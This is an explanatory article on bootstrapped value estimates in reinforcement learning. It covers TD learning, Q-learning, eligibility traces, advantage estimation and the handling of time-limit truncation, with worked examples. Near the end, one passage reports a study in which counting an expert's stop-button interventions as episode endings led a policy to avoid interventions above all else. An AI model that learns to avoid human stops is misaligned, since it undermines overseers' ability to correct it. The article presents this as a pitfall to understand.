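# Bootstrapped value estimates as stand-ins for unobserved long-run outcomes

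## Predicting an outcome before it arrives

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a system called the agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Reward is a number that scores what has just happened, and it often comes long after the actions that earned it. Instead of waiting for it, many standard methods train on a learned prediction of the reward still to come, treating that prediction as if it had been observed. Such a prediction is called a bootstrapped value estimate. The technique dates back to a 1950s checkers program and is now used in robotics and in training language models. Its reliability is less settled than its wide use suggests.

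In *SeeQ* (Singh, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a two-armed robot has to take a hanger off a rod, work it into both sleeves of a T-shirt and hang the shirt on the rod. An attempt lasts one to two minutes at 60 Hz, or 3,600 to 7,200 control steps. In the plain version of the problem, the reward is 1 once the shirt hangs and 0 until then. At step 20, a third of a second in, a gripper may already be closing on the hanger at an angle that will keep it from fitting into the second sleeve. The reward will be 0 either way for another minute or more. If the attempt fails, the learning algorithm then has to divide the blame among thousands of movements, most of them harmless.

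The *state* is the description of the situation that the agent acts on, here the camera images and the robot's joint readings. An *action* is what the agent does next, such as closing the left gripper by two millimetres. The shirt robot chooses short runs of actions rather than single ones, but the same ideas apply. The *policy* is the rule that turns states into actions, now usually a neural network.

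Rewards add up to a *return*, the sum of everything from a given moment on. Most methods shrink later rewards by a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1, so that the return from step t is

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

Murphy (2025) calculates in *Reinforcement Learning* that, with a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 from 15 steps away and 0.84 from 17, so the agent has a reason to finish sooner. In the shirt example, where the reward is 3,600 steps away, the same factor shrinks it to about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶, which is effectively zero, while γ = 0.999 leaves about 0.027. As a rule of thumb, Murphy says that an agent with a discount factor of 1 − 1/T looks ahead roughly T steps.

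A return belongs to one attempt, while a *value function* is the average return over all the attempts that could follow under a stated policy. V(s) is that average from a state s, and Q(s, a) is the average when the agent takes action a in state s and follows the policy afterwards. For example, if the hanger is through one sleeve and the robot succeeds in 60 of every 100 attempts from there, V is 0.6, ignoring discounting. If pushing the hanger further in leads to success 70 percent of the time, and letting go to take a new grip does so 40 percent of the time, the Q values of those actions are 0.7 and 0.4. V is their average, weighted by how often the policy chooses each action, so a robot that pushes two times in three and regrips otherwise has a V of 0.6. All of these values depend on the policy.

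Nobody knows these averages in advance. A *critic* is a learned approximation of V or Q, and the policy it helps train is called the *actor*. If the critic outputs 0.65 for the half-hung shirt, its value error is 0.05. Papers often write V for both the true average and the critic's estimate, which causes much confusion about bootstrapping.

### Waiting, or learning from the next prediction

The straightforward way to train a critic is to run an attempt to its end, add up the rewards that followed each state, and move the estimate for that state toward the total. This total is called the *Monte Carlo return*. It contains no guesswork, but it is available only after the attempt ends, and it is noisy because it includes the effects of all the good and bad luck after that state.

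*Temporal-Difference Learning*, a chapter of the textbook by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, uses a drive home from work to illustrate two drawbacks of waiting for the final outcome. The driver leaves the highway expecting 15 more minutes, but gets stuck behind a slow truck on a narrow road and takes 23. A Monte Carlo learner that corrects half of each error raises its estimate for that exit by four minutes, which is probably too much, since the truck was bad luck. On another day, the driver sets out expecting a 30-minute trip, but after 25 minutes is still in a traffic jam with perhaps 25 to go. The original forecast was plainly too low, but a Monte Carlo learner can't revise it until the driver gets home.

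A learner can revise each prediction toward the next one instead of waiting for the outcome. Sutton (1988) introduced the general method in *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences*, using the example of a weather forecaster who estimates each day the chance of rain on Saturday. The forecast is 50 percent on Monday and 75 percent on Tuesday. A conventional learner waits until Saturday, then raises Monday's forecast if it rained or lowers it if it did not. Sutton's learner raises its estimate for days like that Monday on Tuesday, because the forecast has risen.

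If each correction closes a tenth of the gap, learning from Tuesday's forecast of 75 percent raises Monday's forecast from 50 to 52.5 percent. Waiting for Saturday's outcome moves it to 55 if rain falls and to 45 if not, which averages 52.5 if the chance of rain really is 75 percent. A correct prediction therefore produces the same correction that the outcome would produce on average, four days sooner and without the scatter. But if the true chance is 40 percent, waiting lowers Monday's forecast to 49 on average, while learning from Tuesday's forecast still raises it to 52.5. The method reduces noise but may introduce error, and the size of the error depends on how good the next prediction is.

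The method can help only when evidence arrives in stages. If each forecast concerned only the following day, the outcome would be the first new evidence, and the two procedures would be the same. Sutton traced the idea to Arthur Samuel's 1959 checkers program, which adjusted its evaluation of each position by comparing it with the evaluation of the next. According to Sutton, nobody had proved until 1988 that any method of this kind converges to correct predictions, and his own proof covers a simple linear case.

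Sutton uses a board game to show how learning from an estimate can work better than learning from the actual outcome. A player knows from long experience that a certain position loses nine times in ten. In one game, a position the player has never seen leads to this bad position, but the player gets lucky and wins. A learner that waits for the result rates the new position as winning, because a win is all that has ever followed it. A learner that uses the estimate for the next position rates the new one as bad, which is the better guess. Sutton also gives a case where this reasoning fails. Suppose the bad position usually loses but always wins when reached from the new one. A learner that looks only one position ahead then wrongly rates the new position as bad, because its estimate for the bad position ignores how the game got there.

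Sutton tested the methods numerically on a random walk in which a marker starts in the middle of a row of five squares and moves left or right with equal chance until it leaves the row. The learner has to estimate, for each square, the probability that the marker will leave on the right. Over 100 training sets of ten walks each, the method that waited for the outcome gave worse estimates than every variant that used predictions. When the learner went through each set repeatedly, relying entirely on the next prediction worked best. When it saw each set only once, a mixture of predictions and outcomes did better, with more weight on predictions. The task is very easy, because the learner stores a separate number for each square and always knows which square the marker is on, so the results show that learning from predictions can beat learning from outcomes, but not how often it does.

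Sutton used "bootstrapping" to mean learning from quantities that are themselves learned. A *bootstrapped target* is the reward observed so far plus the critic's estimate of the reward still to come. Statisticians use the same word for an unrelated method, in which they draw many new samples, with replacement, from one data set to see how much a statistic varies.

### Where the data come from

Learning is *on-policy* when the agent learns about its current policy from attempts it has just made with that policy. It is *off-policy* when the agent learns the value of one policy from data collected with another, such as its own earlier policy or that of a person steering the robot by hand.

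*Offline* learning is the strict form of off-policy learning, in which the data set is complete before training begins and the agent cannot try out actions. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) give medicine as an example in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*. Hospitals hold long histories of treatments and their results, but a half-trained policy would not be allowed to treat patients.

*Function approximation* means computing values with a formula, usually a neural network, instead of storing a separate number for every state. The shirt robot needs this because its camera will hardly ever produce the same image twice. The drawback is that training on one state also shifts the estimates for others.

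### Three ways for an outcome to be missing

"Unobserved" covers three different situations.

An outcome is *delayed* when it is unobserved only because it has not happened yet, as with the robot at step 20 and the forecaster on Tuesday. The critic's estimate stands in for the outcome in the meantime. If the attempt continues and someone records the attempt, later rewards will show how good the estimate was.

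An outcome is *truncated* when the recording stops before it occurs. Suppose a robot is putting a shirt on a hanger, and a 60-second limit on every attempt ends the recording when the hanger is through one sleeve. The recorded rewards add up to 0, the same total as when the robot drops the shirt on the floor. Waiting doesn't help, because the recording has ended, but other recordings that continue past a similar state can still provide evidence about the outcome.

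The missing outcome may also be one that would have followed an action nobody took. For example, the operator pushed the hanger further in but could have let go and taken a new grip. The outcome of the new grip is *counterfactual*, so it was never recorded because it never happened. Levine and colleagues argue that offline learning cannot avoid asking about such outcomes, since a policy must at some point act differently from the behaviour in the data to do better than it. Sometimes the data come close to an answer. In their example, a robot that has cooked one soup with onions and meat and another with carrots and cucumbers can probably work out how to cook one with onions and carrots. In other cases the data may contain nothing similar, and the critic will still output a number.

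Even an action that appears in the data can mislead. *Counterfactual Rollouts for Offline Contrastive Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses what the next state would have been under one action, given that the demonstrator chose another, and allows for influences on the result that the data do not contain. For example, the operator may have pulled hard only after seeing from the side that the cloth was slack, which the robot's cameras missed. Hard pulls will then look safe in the recordings, and a robot that pulls hard whenever the picture looks right will tear some shirts.

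The rest of the discussion depends on distinguishing delayed, truncated and counterfactual outcomes. The critic produces the same kind of estimate for all three, but the evidence behind the estimate differs, and so does the chance that anyone will discover an error.

The same bootstrapping formula can estimate an outcome that has not arrived yet or one that would have followed a different action. Singh and colleagues trained their critic on recordings, first on about 40,000 episodes of assorted tasks and then, for the shirt task, on 386 more. When a recording runs to the end of the task, its outcome is already known, so Monte Carlo returns would be enough to score the behaviour of the people who steered the robots. But Singh and colleagues wanted a better policy than that, and they hold that a critic trained on Monte Carlo returns cannot take the robot far beyond the behaviour in its data.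 They therefore bootstrap. To choose the next movement that the critic evaluates in the target, they have the robot's existing policy propose eight candidates and take the one with the highest estimated value, rather than using the recorded movement, whose consequences can be checked. Quite possibly no operator ever made the chosen movement from that state. The target then includes an estimate of what would have happened if one had, and the rest of the recording cannot be used to check that estimate.

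## How a bootstrapped target passes outcomes backward

Bootstrapping works because successive returns overlap. The return from step t is the reward at that step plus the discounted return from the next step:

Gₜ = rₜ + γGₜ₊₁

To get from returns to values, average both sides over everything that can happen after the agent leaves state s under its policy π. The left side becomes the true value of s, written Vπ(s). On the right, the average return from the next state s′ is the true value of s′, which gives

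Vπ(s) = average of [r + γVπ(s′)]

This is the *Bellman equation*, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman. For instance, the half-hung shirt's value of 0.6 is the weighted average of 0.7 after a push and 0.4 after a regrip. The equation is exact if the state contains everything about the past that still affects the future, a condition called the *Markov property*.

A critic that is still learning does not satisfy the equation. The simplest temporal-difference method, one-step TD, closes part of the gap after every step:

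V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

V without the π is the critic's current estimate, and the arrow means "replace with". The bracket is the TD error, which is the bootstrapped target r + γV(s′) minus the current estimate. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets the fraction of this error to add to the estimate. If the episode ends at s′, V(s′) is 0. A Monte Carlo update has the same form but uses Gₜ as its target.

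*Dynamic programming*, an older family of methods, computes the average in the Bellman equation directly, which requires knowing the probability of every next state. TD learning uses only the next state that occurred and averages over many updates. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes TD learning as combining the bootstrapping of dynamic programming with the sampling of Monte Carlo methods.

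An agent that has to choose actions needs Q rather than V. The method called SARSA makes the update

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

where a′ is the action the agent takes next. The name spells out the five ingredients: s, a, r, s′, a′. *Q-learning*, which Chris Watkins introduced in 1989, replaces the next action with whichever one has the highest estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

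Suppose a movement brings the robot to the half-hung shirt. SARSA's target for that movement is 0.7 when the robot goes on to push and 0.4 when it regrips, or 0.6 on average. Q-learning's target is 0.7 every time. SARSA learns the value of the policy in use, including its poor choices, while Q-learning estimates the value of always choosing the best action. As Murphy points out, this lets Q-learning use data from any source, such as old policies or the logs of an existing system, though taking the maximum also biases its targets upward when the estimates are noisy.

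A standard textbook exercise shows the difference between Q-learning and SARSA. An agent has to walk along a cliff, losing 1 point per step and 100 for falling off. It explores by making a random move a tenth of the time. Q-learning learns the short path along the edge and sometimes falls, while SARSA learns a longer path further from the edge and collects more reward during training.

### One reward, three states

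In an example chain, every episode passes through states A, B and C and then ends with a reward of 1. There are no other rewards and no discounting, so the true value of each state is 1. All estimates start at 0, α is 0.5, and the learner updates the states in the order it visits them.

| | V(A) | V(B) | V(C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After episode 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| After episode 2 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
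| After episode 3 | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.875 |

The reward's effect on the estimates reaches one state further back in each episode. In the first episode, the updates at A and B change nothing because V(A), V(B) and V(C) are all 0 when those updates are made. Only C is next to the reward, and its estimate moves halfway to 1. In the second episode, B's target is C's estimate of 0.5, so B rises to 0.25. In the third, A's target is B's estimate of 0.25, so A rises to 0.125.

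During the first episode, A's TD error is 0 even though its value error is 1, the largest possible here, because the TD error measures only how much two neighbouring estimates differ.

A Monte Carlo learner would have all three states at 0.875 after three episodes. It gets A past 0.9 in the fourth episode, while one-step TD needs nine. The chain has no randomness, so bootstrapping has no noise to remove and only adds delay. If the 3,600 control steps of a shirt-hanging attempt were a chain like this one, the estimate for the first step would not change until the 3,600th pass. Updating a stored episode from its end backward greatly reduces this delay, because a single pass moves C to 0.5, B to 0.25 and A to 0.125.

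### Learning from other episodes

Bootstrapping has an advantage when different episodes share states. Sutton and Barto's textbook gives an example with two states, A and B, and eight episodes. One episode starts in A, moves to B with no reward, and ends with a reward of 0. The other seven start in B and end immediately, six with a reward of 1 and one with a reward of 0.

Both methods give V(B) = 6/8 = 0.75 when run repeatedly on these eight episodes until their estimates settle. Monte Carlo gives V(A) = 0 because the only return that followed A was 0, but TD learning gives V(A) = 0.75 because A led to B without reward and B is worth 0.75.

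The Monte Carlo estimate fits the data perfectly, but it rests on a single outcome, and a state worth 0.75 would still produce a 0 one time in four. The TD estimate uses eight outcomes, seven of them from episodes that never visited A. As in the board-game example, the TD estimate is the better prediction only if B is the same situation however the agent reached it.

In *On the Statistical Benefits of Temporal Difference Learning*, Cheikhi and Russo (2023) worked out how much this borrowing helps. In their example, a company tests 100 designs of a web page by showing each visitor one at random. A few visitors click through to a checkout page, which is the same for every design, and a few of those buy. Monte Carlo scores each design by the share of its own visitors who bought. TD learning multiplies the design's click rate by the purchase rate at checkout, which it estimates from visitors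 to all 100 designs.

Their theorem gives the ratio of the two methods' mean squared errors for a state s when there is a lot of data. The ratio is a weighted average over the states that an episode from s can visit, including s itself. The quantity averaged is the share of each state's visits that came by way of s, with more weight on states that the agent visits often after s and that add more noise to the outcome. If 5 percent of visitors click, whatever the design, and 10 percent of those who click buy, about 90 percent of the noise arises at checkout, where only one visitor in 100 came from any given design. The rest arises on the page itself, where that share is 1. The ratio is about 0.10, so Monte Carlo would need roughly ten times as many visitors for the same accuracy.

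The gain can be larger for the difference between two values, which an agent needs when it compares actions. In a simulated process with five states at each stage and 120 steps, Cheikhi and Russo found that TD learning cut the mean squared error about fivefold for the value of a single starting state and up to a hundredfold for the difference between two. Once episodes from the two starting states reach a common state, both estimates use the same value for everything after it, so any error in that value cancels when one estimate is subtracted from the other.

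When episodes from different starting states have nothing in common before the end, the two methods give identical estimates. Whoever defines the states can cause this by accident. If the checkout state records which design the visitor saw, there are 100 separate checkout states instead of one shared state. If it leaves the design out, TD learning will overrate a misleading design that attracts people who click but rarely buy. Cheikhi and Russo leave open how best to balance the two risks.

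### What the chain needs from the data

Estimates pass from state to state, so no single episode has to contain both the action and its outcome. Suppose three recordings each show one step of the chain: A to B, B to C, and C to the reward. Repeated updates bring V(A) to 1, even though no recording includes both A and the reward.

Now suppose the recording of B to C is missing and all three estimates start at 0.4. *Temporal-Difference Learning* allows arbitrary starting estimates, apart from the 0 at the end of an episode. V(C) still rises to 1. V(B) stays at 0.4 because nothing updates it, and V(A) stays there too because its target is V(B). Every TD error the learner can compute shrinks to 0, but V(A) is still 0.6 too low. If the recording of the reward is missing instead, all three estimates stay at 0.4. A bootstrapped value is therefore based on observation only if every link in the chain,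 and the reward at its end, appears somewhere in the data.

This account assumes a table of values, where recordings connect where they contain exactly the same state. A neural network working from camera images has to connect them by giving similar images similar values. Researchers call combining pieces from different episodes *stitching*, and many have held that it requires bootstrapping. Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues (2025) tested this claim in *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?*, using a grid where an agent carries boxes to targets.

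In one test, agents were trained to move boxes from one quarter of a grid to an adjacent quarter, then evaluated on moving them to the diagonally opposite quarter. DQN, a neural-network version of Q-learning trained on bootstrapped targets, did this almost perfectly with one box. Two Monte Carlo methods did much worse than in training, even with one box. With four boxes, DQN's success rate also fell to 0. The agent often carried a box diagonally too early and ended up in an arrangement it had never seen.

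Bortkiewicz and colleagues also trained agents with one of three boxes already in place and then made them move all three. Most of the Monte Carlo methods performed almost as well on this test as in training, much like the bootstrapped ones. The exception was a Monte Carlo version of DQN, which the researchers thought failed because it explored poorly. Enlarging the critic narrowed the gap between training and evaluation for both kinds of method, and it mattered more than the choice between them.

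These results are evidence against any general claim that only bootstrapping can combine experience. They are less relevant to Singh and colleagues' shirt robot, whose designers used bootstrapping to get beyond the behaviour in their recordings. The grid agents gathered 500 million steps of their own experience, in a world with six possible actions, while the robot's critic had a fixed set of recordings.

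### Why the estimates settle

A learner that corrects guesses with other guesses might never settle. With a table and a discount factor below 1, a short argument shows that it does. Let e be the largest value error in the table, and replace every estimate with the average of its one-step target. The true value satisfies the Bellman equation, so the rewards cancel when we subtract it:

(average target) − Vπ(s) = γ × average of [V(s′) − Vπ(s′)]

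No error on the right-hand side is larger than e, so no new error is larger than γe. Each sweep through the table therefore multiplies the worst error by at most γ, which makes the sweep a *contraction*. With γ = 0.9 the worst error halves within seven sweeps, and with γ = 0.99 within 69. Murphy gives the same bound for updates that take the maximum over actions.

The sampled updates of TD learning follow this average with noise added. The estimates converge to the correct values if the learner keeps visiting every state and gradually lowers α. Q-learning also requires the agent to keep trying every action in every state. With γ = 1 the argument fails, since multiplying an error by 1 does not shrink it. The chain of A, B and C still converges because every episode ends. C's target contains no estimate, so C's value becomes correct first, then B's, then A's.

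The proof requires each estimate to change independently. In a neural network, an update that raises V(s) usually changes V(s′) too, and with it the target. Murphy notes that the TD update ignores this effect by treating the target as a constant, and that it does not descend the gradient of any fixed objective. It can therefore diverge, meaning the estimates grow without limit.

A common remedy is a *target network*, an older copy of the critic that computes the targets. For Q-learning the target becomes

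r + γ maxₐ′ Q_old(s′, a′)

The copy stays frozen for many updates, then takes on the critic's current parameters. While it is frozen, training is an ordinary problem of fitting a network to fixed numbers. Some versions instead move the copy a small distance toward the critic at every update.

A drawback of using a target network is that outcomes reach earlier states more slowly. Suppose a table-based critic for the chain fits its targets completely before each refresh, and the copy's values start at 0. C reaches 1 in the first period between refreshes, B in the second and A in the third, however many updates each period contains. A target network also doesn't correct wrong targets. If the old copy overestimates a state's value, the critic will keep learning that error until other data correct it.

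### Mixing observed rewards with predictions

A learner can speed up the news by waiting a few steps before it relies on the critic. The *n-step return* adds up n observed rewards and then one estimate:

Gₜ:ₜ₊ₙ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₜ₊ₙ₋₁ + γⁿV(sₜ₊ₙ)

The n-step target is the one-step target when n = 1 and the Monte Carlo return when n reaches the end of the episode. With a two-step return, the outcome in the chain reaches B in the first episode and A in the second. The worst error in the expected n-step target is at most γⁿ times the worst error in the critic, so a larger n makes the target depend less on the critic.

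A larger n also makes the target noisier. From the half-hung shirt, waiting for the final outcome gives a target of 1 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise, which has a variance of 0.24. The one-step target is 0.7 two times in three and 0.4 otherwise, with a variance of only 0.02. But if the critic overrates the situation after a push, at 0.8 instead of 0.7, the one-step target averages 0.667 instead of 0.6, and its variance rises to about 0.036. Averaging over more attempts will not correct the 0.667 unless the critic improves. If the critic's error stays fixed, averaging one-step targets gives a smaller mean squared error than averaging outcomes for up to 45 attempts. The two methods tie at 46, and averaging outcomes is better beyond that.

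This is a trade-off between *variance*, the scatter that averages out with more data, and *bias*, the systematic error that remains. The best compromise depends on the task and on how accurate the critic already is. On a 19-square version of the random walk, Sutton and Barto got the smallest errors with intermediate values of n.

In off-policy learning, such as learning from a human operator's recording, the n observed rewards reflect n steps of the operator's choices, which the learned policy might not have made. Learners can correct for this by giving more weight to stretches that the learned policy would have been more likely than the operator to produce. But the weights multiply from step to step, so if the learned policy is twice as likely as the operator to choose each of ten actions, that stretch gets a weight of 1,024.

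*TD(λ)* avoids choosing a single n by averaging all the n-step returns, with weights that shrink by a factor λ between 0 and 1:

Gₜ^λ = (1 − λ)(Gₜ:ₜ₊₁ + λGₜ:ₜ₊₂ + λ²Gₜ:ₜ₊₃ + …)

Once n passes the end of the episode, every term equals the Monte Carlo return, which collects all the remaining weight. An equivalent form shows what happens at each step:

Gₜ^λ = rₜ + γ[(1 − λ)V(sₜ₊₁) + λGₜ₊₁^λ]

At every step, the target weights the critic's estimate of the next state by 1 − λ and the next step's target by λ. Setting λ = 0 gives one-step TD, and λ = 1 gives Monte Carlo. In the first episode of the chain, λ = 0.5 gives targets of 1 for C, 0.5 for B and 0.25 for A. With α = 0.5, their estimates become 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, so A reaches 0.125 in one episode instead of the three that one-step TD took.

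In this form the learner has to look ahead for later rewards. It can get nearly the same result as it goes along by keeping an *eligibility trace*, a record of how recently it visited each state. A state's trace rises by 1 at each visit and shrinks by a factor of γλ at each step. Each TD error updates every state's estimate in proportion to its trace. When the reward arrives in the chain, the traces of C, B and A are 1, 0.5 and 0.25, which produces the same three estimates.

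Many methods adjust the policy directly, making actions more likely if they did better than the policy's average and less likely if they did worse. For this they need the *advantage* of an action, Q(s, a) − V(s). At the half-hung shirt, the advantage is 0.1 for pushing and −0.2 for regripping. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, estimate it by adding up discounted TD errors:

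Âₜ = δₜ + γλδₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …, where δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

This equals the TD(λ) target minus V(sₜ). With λ = 0, only the first TD error remains. With λ = 1, every intermediate estimate appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel and leave the observed return minus V(sₜ). An error in V(sₜ) then does no systematic harm to the policy, because it shifts the result by the same amount whichever action the agent took.

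γ and λ both reduce noise by giving less weight to later events, but they bias the result in different ways. Schulman and colleagues take the undiscounted total reward as the true goal. A γ below 1 then distorts the policy's updates even if the critic is perfect, while a λ below 1 does so only if the critic is wrong. In their experiments, which included teaching simulated two-legged robots to run, the best λ was much lower than the best γ. They still regard bias as the more serious problem, because it can lead to a poor policy even with unlimited data.

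With γ = 0.999 and λ = 0.95, for instance, the weight on a TD error falls to 1 percent after 88 steps, or about a second and a half at the shirt robot's 60 steps per second. The reward for a hung shirt comes a minute or more after the first movements, so almost all of its influence on them has to come through the critic's estimates.

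## When an episode is cut off before the outcome

When a time limit cuts off a recording, as with the half-hung shirt, the learner still needs a training target for the last recorded movement. The right target depends on why the recording stopped.

*Termination* means that the episode has reached a state after which no more reward can come, as when a walking robot falls and the task counts a fall as the end. The value of what follows is 0 by definition, so the target is the last reward alone:

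target after termination = r

*Truncation* means that something outside the task, usually a time limit, stopped the episode while more reward could still have come. The target then includes the critic's estimate for the state in which the recording stopped:

target after truncation = r + γV(s′)

This is the ordinary one-step target, as if there had been no cut.

Suppose a machine earns a reward of 1 at every step and never stops. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, its value at any step is 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. Engineers record it for 100 steps at a time. A learner that treats the end of each recording as the end of the rewards computes a return of (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰)/(1 − 0.99), or about 63, from the first step, and only about 9.6 from ten steps before the recording ends. The correct value is 100 in both cases, because the machine's situation is the same.

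With the truncation target, a critic that starts at 0 rises to 100, the only solution to V = 1 + 0.99V, even though no recording contains a discounted return above 63.4. From ten steps before the cut, the observed rewards contribute 9.6 and the critic's estimate contributes 0.99¹⁰ × 100, or 90.4.

If the critic's input doesn't include the time step, the critic can't distinguish the 100 steps and must give them all the same value. Under the mistaken rule, 99 of every 100 one-step targets include the next estimate. The critic's value therefore converges to the solution of V = 1 + 0.99 × 0.99V, which is about 50, as if the discount factor were 0.98. Averaging the cut-off Monte Carlo returns gives an even lower value, about 37.

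### Bootstrapping from the last recorded state

In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2018) named the practice of adding the critic's estimate after a cut *partial-episode bootstrapping*. They first tried it on a small grid with one goal worth 50 points and another worth 20, where each move subtracted 1 point and episodes lasted at most three steps. A Q-learning agent that treated the time limit as an ending always headed for the nearer goal. An agent that bootstrapped at the limit learned to head for the 50-point goal from everywhere on the grid.

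They then trained simulated robots with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a widely used method that adjusts the policy using the advantage estimates of Schulman and colleagues. One of the robots, Hopper, has a single leg and must move forward without falling. After training on episodes of only 200 steps, the version with bootstrapping could hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours. In another test, Pardo and colleagues trained Hopper and a two-legged walker on 300-step episodes, then tested them for up to a million steps. PPO with bootstrapping clearly beat standard PPO on both robots.

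In a third task, a ball had to push a cube to a target. Each target reached earned a reward of 1, and then a new target appeared. Training episodes lasted 50 steps, usually enough to reach one target, and evaluation episodes lasted 1,000. The version with bootstrapping reached far more targets. Without bootstrapping, step 50 counts as the end, so the learner gets no credit for leaving the ball well placed for the next push.

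Recording time-limit cutoffs as true endings also makes stored experience less reliable. How often an agent reaches the limit depends on its policy at the time, so old recordings with these endings misrepresent the current policy. On a grid with a 200-step limit, Pardo and colleagues reproduced an earlier finding that learning gets much worse as the store of past experience grows. When they bootstrapped at the limit, learning was much faster and the size of the store made almost no difference.

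In *Learning to Locomote*, Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020) found significant gains from the same change with TD3, an off-policy method, over ten runs per task. The gains were largest for two simulated robots whose episodes more often reached the time limit. The method also works for cuts at random moments. In *Stochastic Resetting Accelerates Reinforcement Learning Beyond Random Search* (2026), the agent returns to its starting point with a fixed probability at each step. Because the value targets use the transition that would have happened without the reset, the resets do not change which policy is best in a table-based problem.

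### Recording why an episode ended

The same event can be a termination in one task and a truncation in another. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski et al., 2024) gives the example of a car race over a fixed number of laps. If the finish is a termination, the best policy may drive the car across the line so fast that it would crash a moment later. If the finish is a truncation, the agent has to drive as though the race continued, which is somewhat slower but keeps the car on the track.

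When Pardo and colleagues gave Hopper a 300-step task and included the remaining time in its input, it similarly learned to throw itself forward just before the limit to gain distance. This helps when the task ends at 300 steps, but it is a bad way to walk. The remaining time matters in such tasks because an otherwise identical state has a different value with 200 steps left than with two. Without that information, the state lacks the Markov property.

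The same question arises when a driving agent's episodes terminate at a collision. *ReBound* (2026) points out that the critic then estimates the return only up to the first collision. This estimate is wrong if someone will put the car back on the track.

Software often lost the distinction. OpenAI Gym, for years the standard library for connecting agents to simulated tasks, returned a single signal called "done" when an episode ended. A separate field gave the reason, but many programmers did not know about it. Its successor, Gymnasium, returns two signals, "terminated" and "truncated", a change that began with version 0.26 of Gym. The correct target is then

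r + γ(1 − terminated)V(s′)

where "terminated" is 1 after a true ending and 0 otherwise. In the Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API*, the library's maintainers report that they checked the top four search results for "DQN tutorial" in July 2022 and found that only one handled time limits correctly. They rejected several designs that would have let old programs keep running, because their users would never have noticed the error. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the distinction as the most consequential implementation detail in the field.

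Programs can also make the opposite mistake of leaving out the factor (1 − terminated). *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that the critic then learns a value for a future that does not exist. For example, a robot that has just fallen gets credit for whatever value the network outputs for a robot on the floor.

A program can bootstrap in the right place and still use the wrong state. Learners often store episodes end to end, so the state stored after a cut is the first state of the next episode. *rl-triton* (Zehnder, 2026) therefore requires the program to supply the value of the true next state separately. Otherwise, a robot that was falling over when the episode was cut would get the value of a robot standing upright at the start of the next one.

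### When zero is the safer guess

Beechey, Yuen and colleagues (2026), in *Darwin Mobile Agent*, found a case where the textbook target did worse. They trained a language model to operate Android phones on eight tasks, such as setting an alarm or searching for sunglasses, with at most 32 steps per attempt. A second language model judged whether each attempt had succeeded, so returns lay between 0 and 1. Outside events such as system crashes cut some attempts short. The policy learned faster and reached a higher success rate when the learner assumed a future value of 0 after these cuts than when it used the critic's estimate, as the textbook target does.

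In the same experiments, the policy collapsed immediately when the critic was randomly initialised. Random outputs can fall outside the range from 0 to 1, and the false advantages they produce push the policy in arbitrary directions. A warm-up of 30 rounds, which trained the critic before changing the policy, prevented the collapse. So did starting the critic's output at 0.1, which also let the policy begin learning at once. Beechey and colleagues still recommend the warm-up in case the starting value is wrong. Their system normally avoids bootstrapping in the middle of a task by waiting for attempts to finish before it learns from them.

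Comparing the errors from assuming 0 and from bootstrapping reconciles these results with those of Pardo and colleagues. If the true value after the cut is V and the critic's estimate is V̂, assuming 0 adds an error of γ|V| to the target, while bootstrapping adds γ|V̂ − V|. Bootstrapping is more accurate whenever the critic's error is smaller than the size of V. For the machine that earns 1 per step, the critic would have to be wrong by more than 100 for 0 to be the better guess. For a phone task with a 20 percent chance of success from the cut, an estimate of 0.5 is worse than 0.

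The cause of the cut matters too. If a learner counts a crash as an ending, and crashes happen at random regardless of what the agent does, the effect is much the same as slightly lowering the discount factor. A cut that depends on the agent's behaviour is more dangerous. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026), an expert can press a stop button when the policy goes wrong. The stop itself carried no penalty, but counting it as a termination meant losing all later rewards. This was enough to make the policy avoid interventions above all else, and its success rate collapsed.

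Assuming a value of zero after the cutoff can also be optimistic. If the reward for every step is −1 instead of 1, the true value of the endless task is −100, but treating the cutoff as a real ending raises the estimate at the first step to about −63. A policy that could cause the cutoff would then appear to gain by doing so. Zero was pessimistic in the phone tasks because no return there could be negative.

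Some language model training avoids both guesses by not updating the policy on attempts that were cut off. *SynPlanResearch-R1* (2026) and *ScienceIDE* (2026) use a method without a critic, which compares each attempt's reward with the average for a group of attempts at the same task. Both leave cut attempts out of the policy's update but keep their rewards in the average. Cut attempts can be common. In the *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025), a length limit cut off about 40 percent of one model's responses at the start of training.

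That choice still affects the other attempts. Suppose two of eight attempts succeed, two fail and four run out of time, and a success scores 1 and anything else scores 0. The average is 0.25 with the four unfinished attempts and 0.5 without them. Including them raises the advantage of a success from 0.5 to 0.75 and reduces the penalty for a failure from 0.5 to 0.25.

*Truncated Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025) keeps the critic but assumes that the value after the cut equals the last value before it. If there is no discounting and no reward at that step, the last TD error is 0, so the model's last choice gets no reward or penalty from the cut.

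### Consequences beyond every recording

Hopper could learn to hop for a million steps from episodes cut off at 200 because hopping repeats itself. Its position at step 200 resembles positions from the middle of other episodes, where the recording includes what came next. A learner can estimate long-run values from short episodes when the states after the cutoff resemble states it has seen earlier in other episodes.

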